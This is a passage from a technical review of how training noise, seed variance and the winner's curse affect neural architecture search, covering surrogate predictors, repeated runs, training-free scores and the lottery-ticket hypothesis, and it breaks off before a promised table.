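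The gain was smaller in the DARTS space. There the paper used the 500 architectures behind the σ of 0.16 points given earlier, with five runs each. It trained three surrogates on one run per architecture, then compared both their predictions and that single run with the average of the other four runs. The single run was off by 0.138 points on average, the graph network by 0.113, and LightGBM, a decision-tree model, by 0.133. XGBoost, a similar model, did worse than the single run, at 0.151. After a correction for noise in the four-run average, the graph network's prediction was about as accurate as the average of a little under two runs.

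When the surrogates were trained without the architectures found by BANANAS, a search method that mostly tries good ones, they also ranked those architectures less accurately than most other methods' architectures. The paper's explanation is that good architectures are harder to rank. This matters because a search depends most on accurate rankings among good architectures.

Wen and colleagues built a search method, the Neural Predictor, on the same principle. It has three steps:

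- Train N random architectures once each, and fit a graph network that predicts validation accuracy from the design.
- Use that network to predict the accuracy of a very large number of other architectures, which takes almost no compute.
- Train the K architectures with the highest predictions, and return the one with the best validation accuracy.

On NAS-Bench-101, the Neural Predictor was fitted to N = 172 architectures, or 0.04% of the search space. A preliminary model filtered out architectures predicted to stay below 91% accuracy, because some networks in the table train so badly that they distort the fit. The strongest method in the original NAS-Bench-101 paper, an evolutionary search, reached a mean test accuracy of 94.04% after 5,000 trainings. The Neural Predictor reached the same accuracy about 23 times faster, which works out at roughly 220 trainings, including the 172 used to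 fit the predictor. Random search had reached only 93.66% after 2,000 trainings.

Wen and colleagues also had to divide their runs, since every run spent on the predictor left one fewer for the final candidates. When they spent 43 or 86 runs on the predictor, it was too inaccurate to pick good candidates. With 860 it was more accurate, but not by enough to make up for having fewer candidates. They never tried fitting the predictor to repeated runs of fewer architectures, so their experiment shows that single runs can be very efficient, but not that repeats would have been worse. The last step picks the candidate with the highest of K single-run scores, without pooling results across runs, so it is still exposed to the winner's curse. Wen and colleagues note that training more candidates can lower the test accuracy of the one picked.

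### A direct test at equal compute

Dushatskiy and colleagues directly compared spending compute on more architectures with spending it on repeated runs. They searched for networks that outline organs in medical scans and measured quality with the Dice coefficient. The two datasets were prostate scans from 30 patients and heart scans from 100. The search space had 24 choices, 12 for the layout of the network and 12 for the type of block at each position.

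They scored architectures in three ways. The first trained each architecture once and tested it on a fixed set of validation scans. The second trained it five times, with a new seed each time, in a five-fold cross-validation, which splits the scans into five parts and uses each part once for validation. The third ran this cross-validation on three different splits of the scans, for 15 trainings per architecture. All three methods had the same total number of trainings, so those that used more per architecture could test fewer architectures.

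| Trainings per architecture | Architectures, budget 375 | Budget 750 | Budget 1,500 | Budget 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 375 | 750 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 75 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| 15 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

Each training run took about two minutes, so the largest budget came to only about 100 hours on one graphics processor. Each search was run five times, and the five best architectures from each were retrained 15 times apiece, with seeds and data splits that the search had not used. The average of these new scores is the independent score.

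Repeating runs should work well here, because results from two seeds barely agreed on the top prostate networks, and averaging 15 runs raised the better network's wins from 17 to 29 out of 30.

The table gives the independent scores for SAGOMEA, an evolutionary algorithm that uses a surrogate model to save on trainings.

| Dataset | Trainings per architecture | Budget 375 | Budget 750 | Budget 1,500 | Budget 3,000 |
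| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prostate | 1 | 0.712 | 0.717 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| Prostate | 5 | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Prostate | 15 | 0.689 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.717 |
| Heart | 1 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Heart | 5 | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Heart | 15 | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.891 | 0.893 |

At the smallest budget, 15 trainings per architecture were clearly too many, because the search could only try 25 architectures. Five trainings were about as good as one at that budget and became slightly better as the budget grew. Searches that trained each architecture once gained very little from the last doubling of the budget.

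The scores used during the searches were much less accurate. On the prostate scans, with the largest budget and one training per architecture, the best architectures averaged 0.777 in the search but 0.719 when scored independently, an overstatement of 0.058. With five trainings per architecture, the averages were 0.728 and 0.722, an overstatement of 0.006.

The winner's curse may not explain all of that 0.058. The single-run searches used one fixed set of validation scans, and if those scans happened to be easy, every architecture would have scored too high. Whatever the cause, the single-run scores were too high by 0.058, but the architectures chosen were only 0.003 worse than the ones the five-run search found.

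Dushatskiy and colleagues conclude that more reliable scores lead to better architectures if the budget is large enough, but their significance tests support a narrower claim. They tried four search algorithms: SAGOMEA, a version of it without the surrogate, a Bayesian method called TPE, and local search, which improves an architecture one change at a time. Five trainings were significantly better than one only for SAGOMEA, at the largest budget on the prostate scans and at the three largest on the heart scans. (The paper's text gives the smallest budget for the prostate result, but its table lists a p-value of 0.500 for that budget and 0.001 for the largest.) For the other algorithms, the difference was never significant after correction for multiple tests. Fifteen trainings were never significantly better than one.

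Even the significant results are probably weaker than they look. A Wilcoxon test that compares five searches with five others can't give a p-value much below 0.004, but several of the published values round to 0.000, so the tests must have counted the five architectures from each search as separate observations. Those architectures aren't independent, because architectures from the same search are often related and their scores in that search share the same noise.

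The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeds from the effect of data, because both changed from one training run to the next. With so few patients, the choice of scans matters a great deal, and the paper found that rankings from two data splits agree about the top architectures roughly as poorly as rankings from two seeds. Using five seeds with the same validation scans might have helped less, or not at all.

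SAGOMEA's result counts against the strongest version of the pooling argument. Its surrogate already learns from all the architectures the search has trained, and it still did slightly better with five trainings per architecture than with one.

### How noise traps a simple search

Noise does more damage when a search builds on its earlier choices. White, Nolen and Savani (2020) studied this with local search in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*. The basic version starts from a random architecture, trains every neighbour (every architecture that differs by one operation or connection), moves to the best of them and repeats. It stops when no neighbour scores better than the current architecture. A lucky run can therefore make a mediocre architecture score higher than all its neighbours, which ends the search there.

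White and colleagues started a search from each of the 15,625 architectures in NAS-Bench-201, using three versions of the CIFAR-10 scores.

| Scores | Architectures where the search gets stuck | Starts that reach the top architecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of three runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One run | 55 | 6.7% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% |

The last row is a useful check. Each architecture has 24 neighbours, because each of its six connections could use any of four other operations. If the scores are random, an architecture has a 1 in 25 chance of beating all 24, so the expected number of sticking points is 625.

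They then compared local search with random search, evolution, Bayesian optimisation and BANANAS, which uses neural networks to choose the next architecture. Each method could evaluate 300 architectures. With the noise reduced as far as possible, local search beat all of them on NAS-Bench-101 and on a surrogate benchmark for the DARTS space. With the usual noise, it was only about as good as Bayesian optimisation. White and colleagues suggest that some of the complexity of modern search methods may exist mainly to cope with noise.

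But this comparison doesn't count the repeated runs. On NAS-Bench-101, an average of three runs counted as one evaluation, so 300 evaluations would have required 900 trainings. The result shows that noise makes the search harder, but not that removing it by repetition is worth the extra training. White and colleagues recommend reducing the noise through the training recipe, for example by lowering the learning rate gradually, which needs no extra runs.

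A bigger budget can also make local search work well without any reduction in noise. Earlier work had found that local search did badly in the DARTS space. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* simulated searches about ten times as long, and local search went from worse than random search to one of the best methods. A longer search that actually trained the architectures confirmed this improvement.

*Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes a similar problem in evolutionary search for pipelines of small language models that write code. Each pipeline was scored once, on 25 problems, so one lucky answer could raise a score by four percentage points, enough to decide which pipelines survived. When the main pipelines were scored again over five runs, their averages were 5–7% lower, and the best one did not come from the search with the highest score. The paper recommends averaging three to five runs per candidate,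 but it didn't test whether that works better than trying more candidates with the same compute.

### Repeating only the finalists

A search can also divide its runs unequally, trying many architectures once and repeating only the most promising. With the 300 runs from the first table, it could try 200 architectures once and then run the top ten another ten times each. By a rough calculation under the same assumptions, the winner's lead would be about 0.49 points for a σ of 0.13 and 0.42 for a σ of 0.30, compared with 0.45 and 0.36 for the best equal allocations.

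This works because most architectures are bad enough for one run to rule them out. The risk is that the first run was an unlucky one for the best architecture. Bergman, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Don't Waste Your Time*, measured that risk for cross-validation, where each candidate normally gets 3, 5 or 10 trainings on different parts of the data. Their candidates were settings for small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees), and each search had one hour on each of 36 datasets. They compared two rules for abandoning a candidate early:

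- The aggressive rule drops a candidate as soon as its average so far is no better than the average of the best candidate yet found.
- The forgiving rule drops it only if its average so far is no better than the worst single score of the best candidate yet found.

The aggressive rule let the search try about four times as many candidates as full cross-validation, but on roughly half of the datasets the search never found one as good as full cross-validation did. In the neural network searches, the aggressive rule would have dropped the eventual winner after the first training about 40% of the time. The forgiving rule let the search try 2.7 times as many candidates as full cross-validation, and the results were as good or better on about 34 of the 36 datasets.

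These gains were in validation scores. In the example that Bergman and colleagues show for ten-fold cross-validation, they carried over to new data for random forests but not for neural networks. The experiment still gives a practical rule for architecture search. The cut after the first run should leave a margin about as wide as the noise, even if that means repeating some poor architectures.

Some current searches already treat their finalists differently from other candidates, though not always by repeating their runs. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) allows 160 short evaluations of at most one GPU hour each, fully trains only the top eight architectures, and selects the one with the best validation result. It then retrains the architectures on the combined training and validation data and tests them once. This retraining can't inform the choice between them because it leaves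 no validation data. Using a few more seeds in the first round of full training would guard against a lucky winner, and each extra seed would require eight more full training runs.

The number of repeats the finalists need depends on how the result will be used. Suppose two of them differ by 0.05 points and σ is 0.2. Someone who compares a single run of each will pick the worse one about 43% of the time, and so lose about 0.02 points on average. That loss is too small to justify many repeats if the goal is a good network, and the runs would be better used to test new architectures. But a 43% chance of being wrong is far too high for a published claim that one design is better, and reducing it to 5% takes the 87 runs of each calculated earlier.

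## Scoring untrained networks over many initialisations

The search methods described so far all train at least some of the architectures they compare. A training-free score is computed from an untrained network, usually in seconds, and used to predict how well that architecture will perform once trained. The idea is that some architectures suit a task better than others whatever their weights, and that this difference can be detected before training by averaging over many random initialisations.

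### Networks that work with almost any weight

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) searched for architectures that can do a task without any training. A network with a thousand connections has a thousand weights, too many to sample thoroughly, so they gave every connection in a network the same weight, which left only one number to vary.

"Weight Agnostic Neural Networks" tested each architecture with six values of the shared weight (-2, -1, -0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2). The search started from very small networks and modified them by adding neurons or connections, or by changing a neuron's activation function. It ranked architectures by their average score over the six values and by their number of connections, preferring fewer. In a random 20% of cases it used the best of the six scores instead of the number of connections, because some changes need several new connections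 before they improve the score.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the resulting network classified 82.0% of test images correctly with a random shared weight, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points. The best shared weight gave 91.9%, and training each weight separately gave 94.2%. The earlier argument that untrained classifiers average 10% doesn't apply because this network's ten outputs are wired differently from one another, and when all the weights are equal, the wiring determines which output is highest.

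But good performance before training didn't mean better performance after it. An ordinary two-layer convolutional network reaches 99.3% on MNIST. Gaier and Ha also compared their networks with conventional ones on three control tasks, where the score is the total reward:

| Task | Weight-agnostic, random shared weight | Conventional, random shared weight | Weight-agnostic, trained | Conventional, trained |
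| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swinging up a pole | 515 | 7 | 932 | 918 |
| Two-legged walking | 51 | -107 | 332 | 347 |
| Car racing | 375 | -85 | 893 | 906 |

Before training, the weight-agnostic networks scored far higher on every task. After training, the conventional networks scored slightly higher on two of the three, so using the untrained scores to predict the trained ranking would have given the wrong order on those two. The comparison covers only three pairs, and the networks differed in size (the weight-agnostic walker had 210 connections and the conventional one 2,804).

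The networks also depend on the weights being equal. With a separate random weight on each connection, the pole-swinging network's reward fell from 515 to 57. Gaier and Ha first tried searching with separate random weights, without success. The search seemed to work at one point, but a bug had set all the weights to the same random value.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) gives each connection its own random weight, but it looks for a subnetwork that works with one particular draw of the weights. This approach is closer to the lottery-ticket hypothesis than to averaging an architecture's score over many draws.

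### The spread of untrained accuracy

Gracheva (2021), in *Trainless Model Performance Estimation Based on Random Weights Initialisations for Neural Architecture Search*, returned to ordinary random initialisations and asked which property of the untrained accuracies predicts accuracy after training. The first experiment used only 200 MNIST training images, which made training fast and the task harder. The networks had two hidden layers, each with one of 12 widths between 8 and 2,048 neurons, giving 144 architectures. Gracheva measured each architecture's accuracy before and after training with 100 seeds and six learning rates, a total of 86,400 training runs, then kept the best learning rate for each architecture.

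Mean untrained accuracy showed no clear relation to mean trained accuracy. Gracheva had expected one, but the 10% argument applies to these networks, so any differences between their mean untrained accuracies are sampling noise.

The spread of the untrained accuracies was more informative. The architectures whose accuracy varied least between initialisations were among the best after training. Gracheva therefore proposed ranking architectures by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, with lower values being better. Here is the calculation for two invented architectures with five initialisations each:

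| Architecture | Untrained accuracies | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9%, 10%, 11%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| B | 7%, 15%, 10%, 14%, 9% | 11% | 3.03 | 0.28 |

B has the higher mean, but A has the lower coefficient, so the method picks A.

Gracheva argues that a network whose output is stable under random weights will also be less disturbed when training changes the weights. However, a network can also be stable because it ignores its input. Some architectures in NAS-Bench-201 contain no meaningful layers, and their coefficient is exactly zero, the best possible value. The method needs a special rule to exclude them.

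The second experiment tested the coefficient on NAS-Bench-201. Each trial drew 100 random architectures, initialised each one 100 times, measured accuracy on one small batch of images and selected the architecture with the lowest coefficient above zero. Gracheva then looked up that architecture's accuracy after training. The table gives the means and standard deviations over 500 trials.

| Dataset | Random architecture | Lowest coefficient of 100 | Best of the 100 |
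| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.61 ± 13.46% | 91.90 ± 2.27% | 93.84 ± 0.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.83 ± 12.58% | 64.08 ± 5.63% | 71.56 ± 0.78% |
| ImageNet-16-120 | 33.13 ± 9.66% | 38.76 ± 6.62% | 45.67 ± 0.64% |

The score is clearly better than chance. It closes 73% of the gap between a random architecture and the best of the 100 on CIFAR-10, but only 30% on CIFAR-100 and 45% on ImageNet-16-120. The random baseline on CIFAR-10 is low partly because some architectures in the table barely learn, so avoiding those is enough for a large gain. Gracheva also describes the method as filtering out bad architectures more than finding the best one. The remaining 1.9-point gap on CIFAR-10 is about ten times the seed noise of a typical training run.

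If a low coefficient marks a good architecture, measuring it more precisely should help. A standard deviation estimated from ten initialisations is typically off by about 24%, and one from 100 by about 7% (assuming normally distributed accuracies). With ten, an architecture can easily be selected because its few accuracies happened to be close together. On CIFAR-10, going from ten to 100 initialisations raised the accuracy of the selected architecture at eight of nine batch sizes and left it unchanged at the ninth. But on CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy at five batch sizes and lowered it at four. With batches of four images, accuracy fell from 66.74% to 63.38%, which is too much to be chance over 500 trials. So on CIFAR-100, a more precise coefficient can lead to a worse choice of architecture at some batch sizes.

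It's also unclear whether so many initialisations are worth the time. Gracheva compared the coefficient with an earlier score by Mellor and colleagues, which uses a single initialisation and measures how differently the network responds to small changes in different images. That score took 17 seconds for 100 architectures on CIFAR-10, while the coefficient took 190. The architectures it chose reached 91.61% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the coefficient's, and 66.56% on CIFAR-100, which was clearly better. On ImageNet-16-120, the coefficient did better by about 2.4 points.

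### Two constant weights instead of random ones

Two years later, Gracheva (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search via Two Constant Shared Weights Initialisations*, judged that the coefficient was too uncertain, partly because random initialisations add noise. It was also slow, and it only worked for classification. The replacement, epsinas, goes back to Gaier and Ha's shared weights but uses only two values, one tiny and one large:

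- Set every weight in the network to the tiny value, feed in a batch of images, and put all the outputs in one long list. Rescale the list so that its lowest number is 0 and its highest is 1.
- Do the same with the large value.
- Divide the average absolute difference between the two lists by the average of all their numbers.

For example, if the rescaled lists are (0, 0.2, 0.6, 1) and (0, 0.5, 0.7, 1), the average difference is 0.1 and the overall average is 0.5, so the score is 0.2. Higher scores are better.

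The coefficient of variation favours networks that change little between initialisations, while epsinas favours networks that change a lot between two weight settings. The two aren't strictly contradictory, because the first measures accuracy under random weights of similar size and the second measures the pattern of outputs under weights that differ by a factor of up to ten million. But the stability argument can't explain why epsinas works, and Gracheva says a coherent theory is missing.

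Epsinas works much better on NAS-Bench-201. When choosing among 100 architectures on CIFAR-10, it reached 93.39 ± 0.82% accuracy, against 91.90 ± 2.27% for the coefficient, and was about 50 times faster. Its scores had a Spearman correlation with trained accuracy of 0.87 on NAS-Bench-201 and 0.62 on NAS-Bench-101. Gracheva developed the method on NAS-Bench-201, so the NAS-Bench-101 correlation is probably a fairer guide to how it does on a new search space.

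The correlation depends heavily on the choice of the two weights. On NAS-Bench-201, the pair 0.0000001 and 1 gave the correlation of 0.87, but 0.001 and 1 gave 0.31, and 0.1 and 1 gave 0.01. On NAS-Bench-101, the pair 0.1 and 1 gave -0.47, so the ranking tended to be reversed. Gracheva recommends the most extreme weights that don't make too many networks' outputs vanish or overflow, which can be checked without training. Even so, in a sample of 5,000 architectures from NAS-Bench-201, the chosen pair produced a usable score for only 2,957, and the correlation covers only those.

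Gracheva also tried the same formula with two random initialisations in place of the two constants. The correlation on NAS-Bench-201 was then between 0.14 and 0.49, depending on the rule for drawing the weights. The experiment can't show whether randomness was the problem, because two random draws from the same rule also have weights of about the same size, and the formula does badly even with two constants if they are too close together.

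### How much the seed moves a training-free score

Most training-free scores use one random initialisation and one random batch of data, so a different seed gives a different score. Huang, Pedapati and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Is All You Need?*, measured how much this changes the ranking of all the architectures in NAS-Bench-201. They tested two scores:

- NASWOT records which neurons each image in a batch switches on. An architecture scores well if different images switch on different sets of neurons.
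- NASGraph, their own method, turns the network into a graph. It sends a constant signal through one channel at a time, draws a link to each channel in the next block that responds, and uses the average number of links per channel as the score.

One test compared NASWOT and NASGraph scores over eight random initialisations. For each pair of initialisations, the measure was the total number of places that architectures moved in the ranking. On all three datasets, the rankings changed with both scores, but less with NASGraph. Part of the reason is that NASWOT also got a new batch of images each time, while NASGraph uses no images, so the test doesn't show how much of NASWOT's instability comes from the initial weights.

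The correlation between NASGraph's ranking and trained accuracy hardly changed across the eight initialisations. *EZNAS* (2022) reports a similar result for its own training-free score, using seven seeds and 400 networks from each search space. The score's correlation with accuracy varied much less when the seed changed only the initialisation and the input than when it also changed the sampled architectures.

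Averaging a score over more initialisations helps little if its values are already highly correlated between seeds. NASGraph's score has a correlation of 0.78 with accuracy on CIFAR-10. If its values from two seeds had a correlation of 0.95 with each other (an invented figure), averaging over infinitely many seeds would raise the correlation with accuracy only to 0.78/√0.95, or about 0.80. The rest of the error would remain because the score measures something other than trained accuracy. For a noisy score with a correlation of only 0.5 between seeds, averaging could help much more, for instance by raising a correlation with accuracy from 0.40 to 0.57.

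### Comparing distributions instead of averages

Researchers usually deal with a noisy score by computing it several times and averaging the results. Rumiantsev and Coates (2025), in *Variation Matters*, argue that this throws away information, because an average doesn't show how much one architecture's scores overlap with another's.

The search scores each architecture ten times, with a new initialisation and a new batch of 64 images each time, and compares architectures with a Mann-Whitney test. Pairing each of one architecture's ten scores with each of another's gives 100 pairs. If the two architectures are equally good, each should have the higher score in about 50 pairs. The search goes through the candidates one by one and replaces the current best only if the new candidate is significantly better at the 5% level, which means it has the higher score in at least 73 of the 100 pairs.

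Rumiantsev and Coates ran random searches with three training-free scores on eight combinations of search space and dataset, trying 10, 100 or 1,000 architectures per search. They repeated each search 100 times. The test led to better architectures than averaging in 65 of the 72 comparisons, and the average gain across all 72 was 0.49 points. A gain this consistent is unlikely to be luck. The test also takes almost no extra time, because both methods use the same ten values.

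But the gain is small compared with the variation between searches, where standard deviations were mostly 1 to 5 points. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in NAS-Bench-201 for one of the three scores, an eigenvalue score based on the same work by Mellor and colleagues. The last column comes from Gracheva's baselines.

| Architectures tried | Chosen by averages | Chosen by Mann-Whitney test | Best architecture in a sample of that size |
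| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 91.33 ± 1.57% | 92.21 ± 1.66% | 93.06 ± 0.59% |
| 100 | 91.10 ± 1.61% | 91.73 ± 1.43% | 93.84 ± 0.23% |
| 1,000 | 91.25 ± 1.46% | 92.08 ± 1.64% | 94.20 ± 0.13% |

In the middle row, the test is ahead by 0.63 points. If the results are roughly normal and independent, a single search using the test would beat one using averages only about 62% of the time.

The bigger problem is that neither method chooses better architectures when given more candidates. The best architecture in the sample improves by more than a point between 10 and 1,000 candidates, but the chosen one doesn't improve at all. A better statistical comparison can't fix this, because it only identifies the highest-scoring architecture more reliably.

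It is also unclear whether the gain has much to do with initialisation, since the data batch changed too, and Rumiantsev and Coates call the batch the most influential source of variation. SynFlow and a variant of it provide the cleanest evidence. SynFlow feeds a constant input through the network and adds up estimates of each weight's importance, so only the initialisation varies between repeats. With these two scores, the test was no better than averaging in most evolutionary searches on NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, though it helped on a third benchmark. However, some initialisations made the scores explode, which could reduce either the test or averaging to picking at random.

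Rumiantsev and Coates also found some support for Gracheva's first idea. Many training-free scores varied less from batch to batch for architectures that did well after training. But when they added the coefficient of variation to the average score, the search usually did worse than with the test, sometimes by several points. This isn't a fair trial of the idea, because the formula in the paper rewards architectures that vary more.

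### Network size and the best architectures

A training-free score is useful only if it beats simpler ways of guessing which architecture is better, and the simplest is to pick the largest network. *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared eight scores with the number of weights in the network. The table shows Kendall's tau between accuracy and four of the scores. The DARTS accuracies are predictions from a surrogate model.

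| Ranking by | NAS-Bench-201 | DARTS space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of weights | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NASWOT | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Mellor and colleagues' earlier score | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| SynFlow | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| SNIP | 0.40 | 0.05 |

None of the scores did appreciably better than counting weights. NASWOT, the best of them, had a tau of 0.86 with the number of weights in the DARTS space, so there it largely measured network size. More recently, *CoRA-NAS* (2026) concludes that no single training-free score reliably beats network size across different kinds of search space.

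Gracheva's coefficient of variation had no significant correlation with the number of weights in the MNIST experiment, so it measures something other than network size. But the NAS-Bench-201 tests compared it with choosing at random, which is a much weaker baseline than choosing the largest network.

Some scores also have biases that no number of initialisations would remove. SNIP, for example, estimates how much the loss would change without each weight and adds up the results, so networks with exploding gradients get very high scores. Ning and colleagues report a case from NAS-Bench-201 in which adding a skip connection, which lets a signal bypass a layer, raised trained accuracy from 88.52% to 93.99% but lowered the SNIP score from 3,063 to 37.

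Training-free scores, like single training runs, are least reliable among the best architectures. Gracheva's 2023 paper gives Spearman correlations for all architectures and for the top 10% on CIFAR-10:

| Score | NAS-Bench-201, all | NAS-Bench-201, top 10% | NAS-Bench-101, all | NAS-Bench-101, top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epsinas | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| SynFlow | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
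| SNIP | 0.60 | -0.36 | -0.16 | 0.01 |

Some of this drop would happen with any imperfect score, because the top architectures are so close in accuracy. But that can't explain SNIP's correlation of -0.36. Among good architectures in NAS-Bench-201, a higher SNIP score tends to mean a worse network.

Combining several scores can help if they make different mistakes. When Huang and colleagues added each architecture's NASGraph rank to its rank on Mellor and colleagues' earlier score, the Spearman correlation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.78 for NASGraph alone to 0.85. But when Ning and colleagues let three scores vote on each pair of architectures, the result was no better than the best of the three. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, warns that training-free scores may be unreliable in large search spaces and describes them as weak predictors to combine with other methods.

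*ZAPS* (2026) uses training-free scores to choose which architectures to train first, then fits a model that predicts accuracy from an architecture's scores and design. It uses only six of 13 scores, because including several that measure the same thing would count it more than once. In its tests, a model given only the scores eventually matched the full version, but one given only the design never did. So the scores can be very useful to a search that trains some architectures and uses the results to decide how much weight to give each score.

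## The lottery-ticket explanation of lucky runs

If some initial weights suit training better than others, a researcher could save the initial weights from a lucky run and expect them to score well again. The best-known idea of this kind is in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). Frankle and Carbin wanted to know why a trained network can lose most of its weights without harm, while a network that starts out that small is hard to train. They weren't trying to explain differences between seeds.

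### How to find a winning ticket

Pruning means removing weights from a network, usually after training. It can often remove 90% of them with little loss of accuracy. But if someone takes the pruned network, gives it new random weights and trains it from the start, it usually does worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin gave it its old initial weights instead:

1. Draw random initial weights for the full network and save a copy.
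2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of weights that are closest to zero.
4. Set each remaining weight back to its value in the saved copy.
5. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 3 until it is small enough.

The list of which weights to keep is called a mask. It has a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each one that goes. With m for the mask and w₀ for the initial weights, the two networks to compare are

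```
full network:  train w₀      -> test accuracy A, best validation loss at step T
subnetwork:    train m × w₀  -> test accuracy A', best validation loss at step T'
```

A subnetwork is a winning ticket if, when trained alone from its original initial weights, it becomes at least as accurate as the full network in no more training steps. The lottery-ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a winning ticket with far fewer weights than the full network.

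Frankle and Carbin's main example was LeNet, a small network with two hidden layers and 266,000 weights, trained on the MNIST digits. After about seven rounds of pruning, 21% of the weights were left, and this subnetwork reached its best validation loss 38% earlier than the full network did. With 13.5% of the weights left, test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's. With 3.6% left, accuracy had fallen back to the full network's level.

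They also tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with two, four and six convolutional layers. The best subnetworks were between 3.3 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks, and all three networks kept at least their original accuracy until pruning left only about 2% of the weights.

### The same subnetwork with new weights

The mask alone could explain these results, so Frankle and Carbin tested whether the initial weights also matter. They kept each mask and drew new initial weights from the same distribution, three times for each of five tickets. In LeNet pruned to 21% of its weights, the original initial weights reached their lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the new ones and gave an accuracy half a percentage point higher. Accuracy fell below the full network's at about 21% of the original size with new weights, but only at 2.9% with the original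 ones.

The mask did help in some networks. In the two- and four-layer convolutional networks, moderate pruning with new weights kept accuracy steady or improved it.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with larger networks. The table shows test accuracy for LeNet on MNIST and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. VGG-16 is a convolutional network with 14.7 million weights.

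| Network and recipe | Weights kept | Full network | Original initial weights | New initial weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16, low learning rate | 5.5% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| VGG-16, learning rate raised gradually | 1.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% |
| VGG-16, standard recipe | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |

In the first three rows, the original weights nearly match the full network and clearly beat new ones. With the standard recipe, which also gives the best full network, the original weights have no advantage over new ones.

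The amount of pruning also matters. Frankle and Carbin discuss a study by Liu and colleagues in which VGG-19, a similar network, lost up to 80% of its weights and still matched the full network when trained from new random initial values. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this in their own experiments. They suggest that a very large network has more weights than it needs, so the initial values start to matter only after much heavier pruning.

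It matters which connection gets which of the original weights. In further tests on LeNet, Frankle and Carbin drew new weights from the values found in the winning ticket itself, so the weights had a similar spread of sizes but were assigned to connections at random. The subnetwork did little better than with ordinary new weights.

The weights in a ticket moved further during training than the other weights did, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that they happen to start close to their final values. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the procedure keeps weights that end up far from zero, and those are more likely to have moved a long way.

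### Yang and colleagues' conjecture

Many methods search with 8 cells but train the final network with 20. Yang and colleagues suggested that if the lottery-ticket hypothesis is right and some subnetworks do better "mainly due to their lucky initialization", this change of depth could be another reason why these methods struggle to improve much on an average random architecture.

They don't spell out the mechanism, but presumably a design scores well in the search partly because of its lucky initial weights, which the final network doesn't have. The idea fits particularly well with methods that share weights, including six of the eight that Yang and colleagues compared. In these methods, every candidate architecture really is a subnetwork of one large network, so a candidate could look good because its part of that network started with good values.

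However, the luck would disappear even without the change in depth, because retraining the same architecture with a new seed would also replace the initial weights. A search could preserve this kind of luck only by passing on the initial weights with the architecture, and only if the final network had the same layers.

Yang and colleagues' results give a rough check on whether depth matters. On the two CIFAR datasets, DARTS went from 8 cells to 20 and gained 0.32% and 0.23% over random architectures. On three other datasets, it used 8 cells throughout, and the differences were -0.13%, 0.10% and 0.25%. MANAS, another method with the same numbers of cells, showed the opposite pattern, with differences of 0.18% and -0.20% when the depth changed and 0.33%, 1.48% and 0.70% when it didn't. The datasets differ in many other ways, so these comparisons are weak evidence either way.

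The conjecture is also hard to test with search results, because the winner's curse makes the winning design's advantage shrink on retraining, whatever made the original run lucky.

### From tickets to lucky runs

The existence of winning tickets doesn't by itself explain why one seed scores higher than another. That takes a chain of four claims, and the original experiments support them to very different degrees:

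- **Winning tickets exist.** The evidence for this is good in small image classifiers, and in some larger ones with an adjusted learning rate.
- **Some initialisations contain better tickets than others.** This is plausible, but Frankle and Carbin didn't compare the tickets from different initialisations with the scores of the full networks they came from.
- **The quality of the ticket determines the full network's score.** Frankle and Carbin conjecture that gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised subnetwork, and say explicitly that they haven't shown this.
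- **The luck is in the initial weights alone.** If the result also depends on the order of the training data, a good set of initial weights would be lucky only in some runs.

The test with new weights doesn't support the second claim, because the mask came from training the original weights and was therefore tailored to them rather than to the new weights. Even if every initialisation had an equally good ticket, each with its own mask, the original weights would still do better in this test.

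A better test would start with, say, 20 initialisations of the same architecture. For each one, the experimenter would measure the full network's average score over several data orders, find a ticket by pruning, and measure the ticket's average score over other data orders. If the explanation is right, the best full networks should contain the best tickets. Even a strong correlation would leave some doubt about whether good tickets make good networks or the reverse, because the mask comes from the trained full network.

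*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that identifying tickets before training is still impractical. Frankle and Carbin tried the obvious method, removing the smallest initial weights before any training, and the resulting subnetworks did even worse than tickets given new random weights.

### Why a large network would nearly always have a ticket

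The main objection to the explanation is that it makes luck too common. Suppose a network contains N subnetworks, and each is lucky with probability p, independently of the others. Then

```
P(at least one lucky subnetwork) = 1 - (1 - p)^N
```

The table uses p = 1 in a million. The last column assumes that a network with at least one lucky subnetwork scores one point higher than one with none.

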